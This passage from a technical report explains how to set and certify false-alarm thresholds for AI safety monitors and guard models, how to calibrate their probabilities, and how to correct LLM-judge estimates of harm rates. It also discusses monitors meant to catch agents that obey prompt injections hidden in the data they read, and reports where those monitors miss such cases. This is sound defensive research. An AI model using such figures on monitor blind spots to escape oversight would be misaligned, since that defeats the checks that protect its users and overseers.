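The formula counts the next harmless case as if it were already in the record and had set off an alarm. Even with no alarms in the record (A = 0), the team needs 1/(n + 1) ≤ α, so it needs at least 99 harmless cases for a 1% target and 19 for a 5% target. This guarantee requires only that the cases be exchangeable, while Gao notes that the high-probability guarantee also requires them to be independent.

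The formula allows one of the team's 200 prompts to trigger an alarm, so the threshold is the second-highest score. The true FPR then averages 2/201, just under 1%. The next table compares the methods for a 1% target.

| Method | Threshold from 200 prompts | Chance that true FPR is above 1% | Threshold from 1,000 prompts | Chance that true FPR is above 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99th percentile | Third highest | 68% | Eleventh highest | 58% |
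| Control on average | Second highest | 40% | Tenth highest | 46% |
| Control with 95% probability | None | – | Fifth highest | 3% |

When a threshold controls the FPR only on average, more data reduces how far the FPR exceeds the target, but not how likely it is to exceed it. With the second-highest of 200 scores as the threshold, the true FPR falls between 0.18% and 2.35% in 90% of draws. At 100,000 harmless prompts a day, that means 180 to 2,350 false alarms, and the team can't tell from its calibration set where in that range it will fall. With the minimum of 99 prompts, the FPR exceeds 2% in 14% of draws and 3% in 5% of draws.

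Studies of conformal prediction have found the same scatter. Conformal prediction uses a calibration set to build intervals or sets of labels that should contain the true answer at a stated rate (the coverage). A miss corresponds to a false alarm, since both occur when a new case's score exceeds a threshold taken from the calibration scores. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, considered a 90% coverage target with 100 calibration cases. About 46% of calibration sets gave coverage below 90%, and about 10% gave coverage below 86%. Similarly, a monitor calibrated on 100 harmless cases with a 10% false-alarm target would have about a one-in-ten chance of a true false-alarm rate above 14%.

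In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) tested the effect on images of colon tissue. They calibrated the same classifier many times on separate sets of images, again with a 90% target. With sets of ten images, average coverage met the target, but 19% of the sets gave coverage below 85%. It took sets of 200 images before none fell below 85%. They argue that a guarantee about average coverage suits someone who recalibrates with fresh data before each use, whereas a clinic calibrates once and relies on the result for many patients.

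A team that launches one monitor is in the clinic's position, so the high-probability guarantee is the relevant one. Control on average makes more sense for a provider that fits separate thresholds for hundreds of customers on independent records and cares mainly about its total reviewing costs, because high and low false-alarm rates largely cancel out across customers. An individual customer can still have a high false-alarm rate.

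The two studies disagree somewhat about how useful high-probability guarantees are with little data. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues propose one because it remains informative for small calibration sets, though it gives wider intervals, while Kladny and colleagues consider such guarantees meaningful only for very large sets. For alarm thresholds, their usefulness depends on the target false-alarm limit. With 100 harmless cases, the order-statistic rule can certify a 5% limit by setting the threshold at the second-highest score, but it has no usable threshold for a 1% limit.

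### The unit of alarm

So far, each prompt has counted as one chance of a false alarm. An AI agent, however, may take dozens of steps to complete a task, with the monitor scoring every step and stopping the task at the first alarm. Users then care about how often the monitor interrupts a harmless task. If each step has a false-alarm rate p and the steps are independent, the rate for a task of n steps is

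1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each step has a 5% chance of triggering an alarm, independently of the others, the chance of at least one alarm is 40.1% in a ten-step task and 64.2% in a twenty-step task. But steps in one task often resemble each other, so their alarms may not be independent. The rate for a ten-step task can be anywhere from 5%, if an alarm on one step always comes with alarms on all the others, to 50%, if no task ever has more than one alarm. Gao gives these limits and points out that testing more individual steps can't show where between them a monitor lies.

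The remedy is to calibrate on whole tasks. For each harmless task, the team records the highest score among its steps, because an alarm goes off during the task exactly when that maximum exceeds the threshold. The team then applies the order-statistic rule to these maxima. This works however the steps depend on each other, but the sample size is now the number of tasks. A thousand scored steps from 50 harmless tasks count as only 50 cases, too few for a 5% limit. The result also applies only to tasks about as long as those in the sample, since longer tasks have more steps that could set off an alarm.

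Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested this kind of calibration on a monitor that checks text while a model is still writing it. The monitor tracks a score from another model and raises an alarm the first time the score crosses a fixed threshold. They set the threshold on whole labelled sequences with two methods, conformal risk control and a high-probability bound.

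They compared these monitors with two versions of e-valuator, a more complicated method. At each step, e-valuator estimates how much more likely the scores so far would be in a failed sequence than in a successful one, and raises an alarm when this ratio passes a cut-off. The "anytime" version uses a cut-off designed to limit false alarms however long the sequence runs. The "PAC" (probably approximately correct) version sets its cut-off from the highest ratios reached in held-out successful sequences.

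In the first test, the monitors had to flag wrong step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and Mistral-7B solved 26%. The high-probability threshold and the PAC version kept false alarms within the chosen limit, and conformal risk control met its target on average. The anytime version exceeded limits of 5% and 10% on Mistral's solutions, probably because its guarantee assumes the exact ratio and the monitor uses an estimate.

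The simple thresholds caught a competitive share of wrong solutions. At small false-alarm limits, the anytime version caught the most but exceeded the limit. The PAC version and the high-probability threshold caught about the same share, and conformal risk control caught more than the high-probability threshold because its threshold is less cautious. The simple monitors also raised alarms about halfway through the solution, much earlier than the e-valuator monitors. An early alarm matters when the monitor is meant to stop harmful text before the user reads it.

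In the second test, the monitors looked for harmful output. All of them kept false alarms under control, but how much harm they caught depended on the score they used. On FineHarm, a dataset of single exchanges, monitors using a classifier trained to spot harm token by token had a TPR close to 100%. On conversations in which people tried to provoke a model into bad behaviour, monitors using Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, had a TPR that stayed below 80%. The score made an even larger difference when monitors checked Mistral's mathematics. At a false-alarm limit of about 30%, monitors using a specialised checking model caught over 90% of wrong solutions, whereas monitors using Mistral's own confidence in its words caught around 50%.

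The calibration and test sequences came from the same datasets, so these results support using a plain threshold when the calibration data match the data in use. They provide less evidence about a 1% budget. The comparison of scores, for example, used limits from 5% to 50%.

### The true-positive rate

The order-statistic rule uses only harmless cases, so it doesn't guarantee that the monitor will catch any harmful ones. A smaller sample typically requires a higher threshold, which catches fewer harmful cases. In an invented example, a monitor's harmless scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its harmful scores follow the same distribution shifted up by 3. If the team knew these distributions, it could set an FPR of exactly 1% and catch 75% of harmful cases. With 10,000 harmless cases, the certified threshold typically catches 73%, with 1,000 it catches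 66%, and with 299 it catches 57%.

With 299 cases, the TPR also depends heavily on chance, because the threshold is the highest harmless score in the record. The TPR falls between 28% and 75% in nine out of ten draws. A single unusual prompt can determine where in that range it lands, just as one harmless prompt with a score of 68 ruined monitor A's result in the table of ten cases.

Gao applied the order-statistic rule, at 95% confidence, to activation monitors in four settings. The first monitor screened for high-stakes inputs, and the second predicted whether a model would refuse a request. The third predicted whether an agent in AgentDojo, a test environment for AI agents, would obey malicious instructions hidden in the data it read. The fourth predicted whether a web-browsing agent would fail its task. In the table, these target events count as positives and everything else counts as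 harmless.

| Setting | Harmless calibration cases | AUROC | FPR / TPR at 5% limit | FPR / TPR at 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs | 69 | 0.945 | 1.0% / 50.0% | 2.0% / 64.6% |
| Refusals | 372 | 0.934 | 1.8% / 71.9% | 8.7% / 77.8% |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 0.803 | 0% / 5.3% | 18.7% / 52.6% |
| Web agent | 23 | 0.874 | No threshold | No threshold |

The first two monitors have similar AUROCs, but at the 5% limit one catches half of the target cases and the other catches 72%. Part of the difference comes from sample size, because with 69 harmless cases the threshold has to be the highest harmless score, while with 372 it can be the twelfth-highest.

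A second AgentDojo monitor, which averaged the activations over the whole request, did worse despite an AUROC of 0.922. At the 5% setting, it caught none of the 38 harmful cases. It raised no alarms on the 75 harmless cases either, so the FPR alone would not have revealed the failure. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for its detection rate extends only to 9.3%, so bad luck with the harmful sample is not enough to explain the result.

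Some of the contrast comes from a change of unit. Gao ran the agent ten times on each case. The AUROC of 0.922 ranks individual runs, whereas the alarm rates count cases, using the highest score among each case's harmless runs and the highest among its harmful ones. The unit also made a large difference for a comparison monitor that used only visible text and other information available outside the model. At the 5% limit, it caught 5 of 14 harmful cases with one run per case, but only 2 of 38 with ten runs per case and a newly calibrated threshold. This shows that the same scores can support very different claims, although Gao made the comparison after seeing the main results, and the two versions differ in which cases they count as harmful.

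The team would not get a threshold for the web agent, because its 23 independent harmless cases are fewer than the 29 needed for a 10% limit or the 59 needed for a 5% limit. Gao's procedure then raises no alarms and reports that it has no valid setting, rather than counting the absence of false alarms as a success.

A team that wants a guaranteed TPR can apply the same methods to harmful cases. Schirmer and colleagues limit the share of unsafe sequences that the monitor misses and accept whatever false alarm rate results. Limiting misses to 5% with 95% confidence takes at least 59 independent harmful cases, by the same formula as before. These cases also need to resemble the attacks the monitor will meet, and representative attacks are harder to collect than representative harmless prompts. If the monitor doesn't separate harmful from harmless cases well enough, no threshold will satisfy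 limits on both misses and false alarms.

Training a monitor for a low false-positive rate (FPR) may help. For the refusal monitor, Gao tried a training objective that rewarded good ranking only where the FPR was below 10%. The AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the certified 10% setting the TPR rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and the FPR fell. A version for the 5% setting lowered the TPR from 71.9% to 57.4%. Gao had inspected the test results before trying either version, so the gain needs confirming on fresh data.

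### Subgroups and changed conditions

A monitor can stay within a limit on overall FPR and still have a much higher FPR for some groups of users. In AgentDojo, for example, the text-based monitor had an overall FPR of 2.7% at the 5% setting, but both of its false alarms came from tasks in a simulated Slack workspace, where the FPR was 14.3%. Two false alarms are too few to estimate the rate in that group.

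Certifying groups separately multiplies the data needed. For five groups of users and a 1% limit in each, the team would need 299 harmless prompts per group, or 1,495 in total. To be 95% confident that all five limits hold at once, it could allow each a 1% chance of failure, which raises the requirement to 459 prompts per group, or 2,295 in total. Picking whichever of several calibrated monitors has the most detections also weakens the guarantee, because that monitor may well be one that exceeds the limit. Selective reporting weakens the evidence from clean test records in much the same way.

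The AgentDojo monitors also show how false alarms can rise when the test cases differ from the calibration cases. At the 10% setting, the main activation monitor raised false alarms on 14 of 75 harmless cases (18.7%), and the text-based monitor and a combination of the two each did so on 15 (20.0%). The activation threshold was the fifth-highest of 100 calibration scores, for which the order-statistic rule gave a 95% upper confidence bound of 8.9% on the true rate. Gao calculated that if both sets came from the same distribution, a threshold chosen in this way would give 14 or more false alarms only 0.17% of the time, allowing for chance in both sets.

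Ordinary sampling error is therefore an unlikely explanation. Only the user tasks were new, while the agent, the type of attack and the monitor stayed the same. The test covered one small agent and one type of attack, so it can't show how common such failures are. But a team about to launch should expect at least new user tasks, and a later section covers how larger changes affect thresholds.

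## Turning scores into probabilities with few labels

A prompt that barely crosses an alarm threshold raises the same alarm as one that scores far above it. To estimate how likely each prompt is to be harmful, the team needs labelled examples of both harmful and harmless prompts, and harmful ones are scarce.

### When a threshold is not enough

Take the invented monitor from the previous section, with normally distributed scores centred on 0 for harmless prompts and on 3 for harmful ones. If 1% of prompts are harmful, Bayes' rule gives the log-odds of harm at score s:

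ln[P / (1 − P)] = 3s − 4.5 + ln(0.01/0.99) ≈ 3s − 9.1

A prompt scoring s = 2.33, the threshold for a 1% FPR, has an 11% chance of being harmful. At the earlier cost ratio of fifty to one, review is worthwhile above a probability of 2%, so the 1% FPR budget is too tight. Lowering the threshold to s = 1.73, where the probability reaches 2%, would raise the share of harmful prompts caught from 75% to 90% and the share of harmless prompts flagged from 1% to 4%.

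Reviewers who start with the highest score don't need probabilities, because calibrating scores with a strictly increasing map leaves the order of cases unchanged. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) studies when a system can safely hand a case to a simpler model. Across 35 datasets, recalibration cut the average calibration error (defined below) from 0.215 to between 0.050 and 0.077, but the share of cases handed over did not rise. Probabilities matter for the order of review when cases differ in severity, since a 5% chance of help with a weapon may warrant review sooner than a 60% chance of an insult.

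Teams also need probabilities to combine monitors, because raw scores from different monitors have no common unit. Suppose two monitors each give a prompt a 20% chance of being harmful when 1% of all prompts are harmful. Each has multiplied the odds of harm by about 25. The combined probability is 86% if their scores are independent within each class, but it stays at 20% if both respond to the same words. Teams need labels to tell which case applies. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) similarly argues that adding another LLM judge to a panel can add information, but only if there are enough labels to learn how to use it.

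### The maps and how to fit them

A guard model is a language model trained to label prompts or replies as safe or unsafe. It gives a probability of harm, p, based on the probabilities it assigns to the words "unsafe" and "safe". If p is unreliable, a team can correct it with a map fitted on labelled cases, without retraining the model. Most of these maps use the logit z = ln[p/(1 − p)] and the function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns a logit back into a probability. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of calibration methods, gives the formulas.

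| Method | Calibrated probability | Fitted numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | σ(z/T) | 1 |
| Platt scaling | σ(az + b) | 2 |
| Beta calibration | σ(a ln p − b ln(1 − p) + c) | 3 |
| Isotonic regression | A step function of p that never decreases | One per step |
| Histogram binning | The share of harmful cases in the bin containing p | One per bin |

For the first three methods, software chooses the numbers that minimise the log loss on the labelled cases. With q as the calibrated probability and y as 1 for a harmful case and 0 for a harmless one, this is

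log loss = −(1/n) Σ [y ln q + (1 − y) ln(1 − q)]

A temperature above 1 pulls every probability toward 50%. With T = 2, a stated 99% becomes 91% and 90% becomes 75%, while 50% stays the same. Temperature scaling therefore can't correct a monitor whose probabilities are all too high. Platt scaling can, because b shifts every log-odds by the same amount. It also works for a probe, whose raw score can replace z. Beta calibration can stretch the low and high ends by different amounts, and reduces to Platt scaling when those amounts are equal.

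Isotonic regression minimises the squared difference between labels and fitted probabilities, requiring only that the probability never falls as p rises. The algorithm sorts the cases by p and starts with each label as its own block. Whenever a block has a lower average than the one before it, the algorithm merges the two. For example, labels of 0, 1, 0, 1 become fitted probabilities of 0, ½, ½, 1.

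The more parameters a method fits, the more its result depends on which cases happen to be in the sample. To isolate this effect, suppose a monitor is already perfectly calibrated, with values of p spread evenly from 0 to 1, so any change the map makes is an error. The next table gives the standard deviation of the fitted probability, in percentage points, for cases with a true probability of 90%. The figures come from large-sample formulas, which are only a rough guide at 50 labels.

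| Method | 5,000 labels | 500 labels | 50 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 0.6 | 1.9 | 6.0 |
| Platt scaling | 0.7 | 2.1 | 6.8 |
| Beta calibration | 0.9 | 2.8 | 9.0 |
| Isotonic regression | 2.1 | 4.6 | 9.9 |
| Ten equal bins | 1.3 | 4.2 | 13.4 |

Binning also has an error of up to five points that more data can't remove, because it gives every case in a bin the same probability. The example favors temperature scaling because T = 1 is exactly right. If all of a monitor's probabilities were too high, temperature scaling's error would level off as labels accumulate, while Platt scaling's would keep falling.

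The example also has equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases. If only 2% of prompts are harmful, a random sample of 50 contains one harmful prompt on average, and 36% of such samples contain none. Platt scaling can fail even when the sample has a few harmful cases. If they all score higher than every harmless one, the log loss keeps falling as a grows, and the fit pushes all the probabilities toward 0 or 1. Platt's original 1999 method prevents this by replacing the label 1 with (n₁ + 1)/(n₁ + 2) and the label 0 with 1/(n₀ + 2), where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of harmful and harmless cases.

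### Why the usual error measure misleads

Most studies measure calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts cases into bins by predicted probability and compares each bin's average prediction, p̄ₖ, with its share of harmful cases, ȳₖ:

ECE = Σ (nₖ/n) |ȳₖ − p̄ₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of cases in bin k. Studies of guard models often use the model's confidence in its own verdict instead of the probability of harm, and compare that confidence with the share of correct verdicts.

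With 100 labels and ten bins, a perfectly calibrated monitor whose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 would have an ECE of about 0.10. Each bin holds only about ten cases, so chance creates gaps between the average prediction and the observed rate of harm. These gaps don't cancel out, because the formula takes absolute values. If a bin's average prediction is 75%, the closest possible results, seven or eight harmful cases, leave a gap of 0.05. For an average prediction of p, the average gap from chance alone is about 0.8√(p(1 − p)/10). The ECE due to chance is roughly 0.31√(number of bins/number of labels), which with ten bins is 0.03 for 1,000 labels and 0.01 for 10,000. It is smaller when most predictions are close to 0 or 1.

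A low ECE can also be uninformative. A monitor that gives every case the same probability, equal to the overall share of harmful cases, has an ECE near zero but doesn't separate harmful cases from harmless ones. For this reason, Berta and colleagues rank methods by the Brier score, the average of (q − y)². In their tests, binning methods did well on ECE but often made the Brier score worse. The Brier score and the log loss need no bins, and on fresh data neither has a systematic small-sample bias. Both depend on ranking as well as calibration, so they are most useful for comparing maps applied to the same monitor. For reference, a constant prediction of 50% has a Brier score of 0.25 and a log loss of 0.69.

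A team that wants the ECE itself can subtract an estimate of its bias, as *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) proposes. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) sets out the steps:

1. Treat each bin's harmful share as the centre of a normal distribution with variance ȳₖ(1 − ȳₖ)/nₖ.
2. Calculate the average ECE if the shares were drawn from those distributions.
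3. Subtract the measured ECE from this average to estimate the bias.
4. Subtract the bias from the measured ECE.

In the example with 100 labels, this lowers the expected ECE only from about 0.10 to about 0.06. Squaring the gaps allows a more complete correction:

Σ (nₖ/n) [(ȳₖ − p̄ₖ)² − ȳₖ(1 − ȳₖ)/(nₖ − 1)]

For a perfectly calibrated monitor, this averages zero if all cases in a bin have the same prediction, though any one sample can give a negative value. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found less bias with equal numbers of cases per bin than with bins of equal width. An estimator that also assumed that harm rises with the score had a mean absolute bias 31% lower than the debiased ECE.

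A simulation can test whether an ECE is larger than chance would produce. The team assumes the monitor's predicted probabilities are correct, draws random labels from them a few thousand times and calculates the ECE each time. In the example, about 5% of the simulated values would exceed 0.14, so a measured ECE of 0.12 is not evidence of either miscalibration or good calibration.

A simpler check compares the average prediction with the overall share of harmful cases. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that the true calibration error is at least as large as the gap between these two numbers. With 100 labels and evenly spread predictions, a gap above 0.08 is unlikely to be due to chance. But a monitor can pass this check if its errors cancel out. In one of the paper's examples, cases given a 25% probability are positive 75% of the time and cases given 75%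 are positive 25% of the time, so the averages match even though every prediction is off by 50 percentage points.

### Guard models with and without shift

*Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) reports that Guo and colleagues (2017) found that a single temperature worked surprisingly well for deep neural networks. Ovadia and colleagues (2019) later found that calibration commonly gets worse under distribution shift.

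On data without a deliberate shift, results from Berta and colleagues largely support using simple maps. In nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular and image data, the best methods for two-class problems were Platt scaling on logits, beta calibration and Platt scaling with an added squared term. But on older types of models for tabular data, no method consistently beat leaving the probabilities unchanged. They also found that a map with many parameters can do well if its fitting procedure penalises complexity, so the number of parameters alone isn't enough to choose between maps.

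*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard models on 12 public benchmarks. The models' average ECEs ranged from 14.4% to 28.5% on prompts and from 11.4% to 28.0% on replies. A model could be far better calibrated on one dataset than on another. WildGuard, which had the lowest average ECE on prompts, had an ECE of 4.4% on SimpleSafetyTests and 33.8% on OpenAI's moderation dataset.

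They also fitted a temperature for each model on XSTest, a small set of test prompts, and applied it to the other datasets. The original Llama Guard's ECE fell from 20.5% to 9.4% on XSTest, but its average across the six other prompt datasets fell only from 29.8% to 29.1%. Of the six models that classify prompts, three improved on this average and three got worse, all by less than one point. The temperatures helped more on replies, where average ECE fell by 0.5 to 3.3 points for eight of the nine models. A temperature fitted on one dataset leaves most of the error in place on another, though it helps when the model is similarly overconfident on both.

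Newer guard models are still miscalibrated. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) compared 13 models on seven datasets that they had not used to train their own model. Their model had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE), at 8.8%, followed by Llama Guard 3 at 9.5%. The highest was 25.8%. The largest Qwen3Guard model was the best on average at ranking unsafe cases above safe ones, but its ECE averaged 13.8% and ranged from 3.2% to 26.9% across datasets.

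Llama Guard 4 and NemoGuard had nearly equal ECEs, 12.7% and 12.6%, but very different log losses, 1.69 and 0.50. Llama Guard 4's log loss is more than twice that of a constant 50% prediction, which suggests it made some very confident mistakes.

ECE figures from different papers are hard to compare. Lek and colleagues report an ECE of 20.6% for WildGuard on OpenAI's moderation dataset, while Liu and colleagues report 33.8%. Differences in binning or in how each team ran the model may explain the gap.

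*CorrectGuard* (2026) uses a second model to estimate the probability that a guardrail's decision is correct. On 13 held-out datasets, the second models were good at ranking correct decisions above incorrect ones, but even the best pairing of guardrail and second model had an average ECE of 0.206. Small samples can inflate ECE, but that bias alone is unlikely to explain errors this large on datasets of ordinary benchmark size.

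### Recalibrating with a few new labels

Afrin and Shihab tested how much a few labels from the new domain help. Eight small open models judged answers by stating the probability that each was correct. There were 40 answers from each of eight domains, including mathematics, coding and summarisation. For every ordered pair of domains, they fitted maps on 24 labels from the old domain or 16 from the new one, then tested them on 24 other answers from the new domain, giving 448 transfers in total. Each Brier score below is the reported starting average plus the method's average change.

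| Map | Labels used | Average Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.414 | – |
| Temperature, old domain | 24 | 0.267 | 13% |
| Platt, old domain | 24 | 0.362 | 34% |
| Beta, old domain | 24 | 0.368 | 34% |
| Isotonic, old domain | 24 | 0.336 | 33% |
| Temperature, new domain | 16 | 0.243 | 9% |
| Platt, new domain | 16 | 0.278 | 12% |

Temperature scaling on 16 new labels did best, but its average Brier score was barely below the 0.25 that always predicting 50% would get. These judges ranked answers poorly (average AUROC 0.61) and were extremely overconfident. Most of the gain probably came from pulling their probabilities toward 50%, which also explains why a temperature from another domain worked nearly as well.

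Platt scaling benefited much more from new labels. Its b term carries over the old domain's share of correct answers, which can be far from the new domain's share. In 20.3% of the old-domain fits, the slope was close to zero, so the map gave almost every answer the same probability.

Results from stronger judges are better evidence for using new labels. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters started with an average Brier score of 0.299. Platt scaling fitted on an old domain worsened it by 0.018, while fitting on 16 new labels improved it by 0.118, to well below 0.25. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started at 0.232. Platt scaling fitted on the old domain worsened its score by 0.052, and fitting on the new domain improved it by the same amount. The Claude result covers only one judge on eight domains, with 24 test answers in each.

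Sixteen labels can correct gross overconfidence, but they are too few for precise probabilities. With 16 labels and a true probability of 90%, the formula behind the earlier table gives the temperature-scaled estimate a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, even in that favourable example. The study tested only one number of labels from the new domain, so it doesn't show how quickly more labels would help.

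Some methods use no new labels. Liu and colleagues adjusted each guard model's probabilities by its verdict on a blank input. This lowered average ECE on prompts for five of six models but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%. No method can guarantee accurate probabilities without labels or further assumptions, as Afrin and Shihab prove with a simple example. Suppose every case in the new domain has the same input and score, and the true rate is either 25% or 75%. The unlabelled data look identical either way, so any single estimate must be at least 25 points off in one of the two situations. *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models* (2024), which recalibrates from unlabelled examples, must therefore rely on what the new domain shares with other domains.

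A map can also improve the average score and still lead to worse decisions. Afrin and Shihab simulated a rule that accepted an answer if its probability was at least 50% and otherwise abstained for a fixed penalty. Platt scaling fitted on the other domains raised the average penalty from 0.507 to 0.728, because it pushed many answers below 50% and cut the share accepted from 74% to 37%. To support good decisions, the map needs to be accurate near the probability at which the team acts. A team that reviews prompts above 2% needs many labels to check this, because finding one harmful case among prompts with a true probability of 2% takes 50 labels on average.

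## Correcting an imperfect judge with a few human labels

Many evaluations only need to estimate the share of a model's outputs that are harmful. Suppose the team samples 10,000 of its assistant's replies before launch and has an LLM judge label them all. The judge flags 12% as harmful. People have labelled another 100 replies, and comparing their labels with the judge's shows that the judge misses some harmful replies and flags some harmless ones. The team wants to know θ, the true share of harmful replies among the 10,000.

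### The Rogan–Gladen correction

The flagged replies consist of harmful ones that the judge catches and harmless ones that it gets wrong. The share flagged, p, is therefore

p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Suppose 20 of the 100 human-labelled replies are harmful, and the judge flags 16 of them and passes 76 of the 80 harmless ones. Its sensitivity is then 0.80 and its specificity 0.95, so the corrected rate is 0.07/0.75, or 9.3%.

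This result depends heavily on the judge's specificity. If that is 0.92 on the new replies, the corrected rate is 5.6%. At 0.88, false alarms alone would account for the whole 12%, and below that the formula gives a negative rate. The Wilson interval for 76 out of 80 runs from 0.88 to 0.98, so the human labels barely rule out a model that never does harm.

A negative estimate means the judge flagged a smaller share of outputs than its measured specificity implies it would flag by mistake. This happens either by chance or because the judge behaves differently on the new outputs. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) replaces negative estimates with zero. This avoids reporting an impossible value, but a reader who sees only the zero can't tell whether the correction gave zero or failed.

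The raw rate is right only when missed harms and false alarms are equal in number. In the example, this happens at a true rate of 20%. The judge overstates harm below that rate and understates it above. When failures are rare, most of the judge's errors are false alarms. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives a case where the true rate and the false-positive rate are both 0.1%, and about half of everything flagged is harmless.

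Low sensitivity makes the corrected defect rate uncertain. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that caught roughly a fifth of the defects in the work of transaction agents. If such a judge flags 10% of cases, the true defect rate could be anywhere from 29% to 56%, depending on the judge's exact error rates. In part of the study the judge flagged nothing, so no correction could recover the defect rate.

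### Sampling error in the judge's error rates

The formula combines three estimates, each with its own sampling error. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) give the approximate variance of the corrected rate. Writing Se for sensitivity, Sp for specificity and J for Se + Sp − 1, it is

Var(θ̂) ≈ [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / J²

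Here n is the number of replies that only the judge labelled, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful replies that people labelled. In the example, the standard error is 3.2 percentage points. About 86% of the variance comes from the specificity estimate, 12% from the sensitivity estimate and 2% from the 10,000 judge labels, so running the judge on a million more replies would hardly reduce it. Lee and colleagues recommend a 95% interval that adds one success and one failure to the counts behind each of the judge's rates. In the example, this interval runs from 1.3% to 15.4%.

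J measures how much more often the judge flags harmful replies than harmless ones. At J = 0, it flags both equally often, so its labels contain no information about θ. When J is close to zero, dividing by J magnifies every error in the numerator. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.60, J is 0.20 and errors are multiplied by 5, compared with 1.3 in the example.

The team can reduce the variance by choosing how many replies of each class people label. For a judge with low error rates, Lee and colleagues derive the approximate rule

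m₀/m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − Sp)/(1 − Se)]

In the example, the ratio is 7.3 × 0.5, or about 3.7, which means 79 harmless and 21 harmful replies out of 100, close to the team's 80 and 20. An equal split would raise the standard error from 3.2 to 3.8 points. Since the error rates are unknown at the start, Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling about ten replies of each class, estimating the ratio from those, and then dividing the remaining labels to match.

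A reply's class is unknown until someone labels it, so at a harm rate of 9.3%, finding 20 harmful replies takes about 215 labels on average. Looking only among the replies that the judge flagged would make its measured sensitivity 100%, because the judge caught every harmful reply in that group.

The team might also get a more precise estimate without the judge. If people label 100 replies drawn at random, the share they find harmful has a standard error of 2.9 points, slightly less than the corrected estimate's 3.2. Lee and colleagues work out when a judge helps, assuming unlimited judge labels and a large human-labelled sample. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, the corrected estimate is more precise than human labels alone only when the true rate is between 17% and 83%. For the judge to help at a true rate of 1%, its sensitivity and specificity would both have to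 be about 99%. They tested seven judges on human preferences from Arena, and for all seven, human labels alone gave a more precise estimate than the corrected one. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark of chatbot answers, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough to help.

Uncertainty about the judge also makes it harder to certify that a model is safe enough. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts a limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the share of replies the judge may flag, then subtracts a margin for sampling error in all three estimates. In the example, if the limit is 15%, the judge would flag 16.3% of replies from a model exactly at the limit. Subtracting the margin of 4.1 points leaves a threshold of about 12.2%, so the model just passes with the observed 12%. If the team knew the judge's error rates exactly, the same 12% would be low enough to certify the model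 at a stricter limit of about 10%.

### Prediction-powered inference

A different approach avoids dividing by J. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) estimates the judge's net error and subtracts it:

1. Calculate the share of the large sample that the judge flags.
2. Draw a random sample of the same model's outputs and have both people and the judge label it.
3. Subtract the share that people call harmful in this sample from the share that the judge flags.
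4. Subtract that difference from the share in step 1.

Suppose people find 10 harmful replies in a random sample of 100, and the judge flags 13 of the same 100. The judge overstates the harm rate in that sample by three percentage points. If it flags 12% of a second sample, the corrected estimate is 12% − 3% = 9%. If both samples are random draws from the same outputs, this estimate is right on average, whatever mistakes the judge makes.

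PPI++ adds a weight, λ, that controls how much the judge counts:

θ̂ = human rate + λ × (judge's rate in the large sample − judge's rate in the human-labelled sample)

With λ = 0 the estimate uses only the human labels, and with λ = 1 it is ordinary PPI. In the example, the judge flagged 13% of the human-labelled sample but only 12% of the large one, a sign that the small sample happened to contain slightly too much harm. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the λ that minimises the variance:

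λ = [n/(n + m)] × θ(1 − θ)J / [p(1 − p)]

Here m is the number of human-labelled outputs. The weight is about 0.6 in the example, so the estimate is 10% − 0.6 × 1% = 9.4%. A poor judge has a small J and gets little weight, so PPI++ relies mostly on the human labels in cases where Rogan–Gladen becomes unstable.

The next table compares the methods when humans label 100 randomly chosen replies. It assumes the judge from the example and a true harmful-reply rate of 9.3%. The figures are approximate because they come from large-sample formulas, and the human-labelled sample contains only about nine harmful replies.

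| Method | Standard error (points) | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 2.9 | ±5.7 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 3.2 | ±6.4 |
| PPI | 2.5 | ±5.0 |
| PPI++ | 2.2 | ±4.2 |

With PPI++, the 100 human labels give an estimate about as precise as 180 human labels would give alone. The gain depends on the squared correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones, which is 0.45 here. Arawjo recommends using a judge only if it is at least 0.4 and considers a judge below 0.2 too poor to use. The evalstats package also requires at least 15 human labels.

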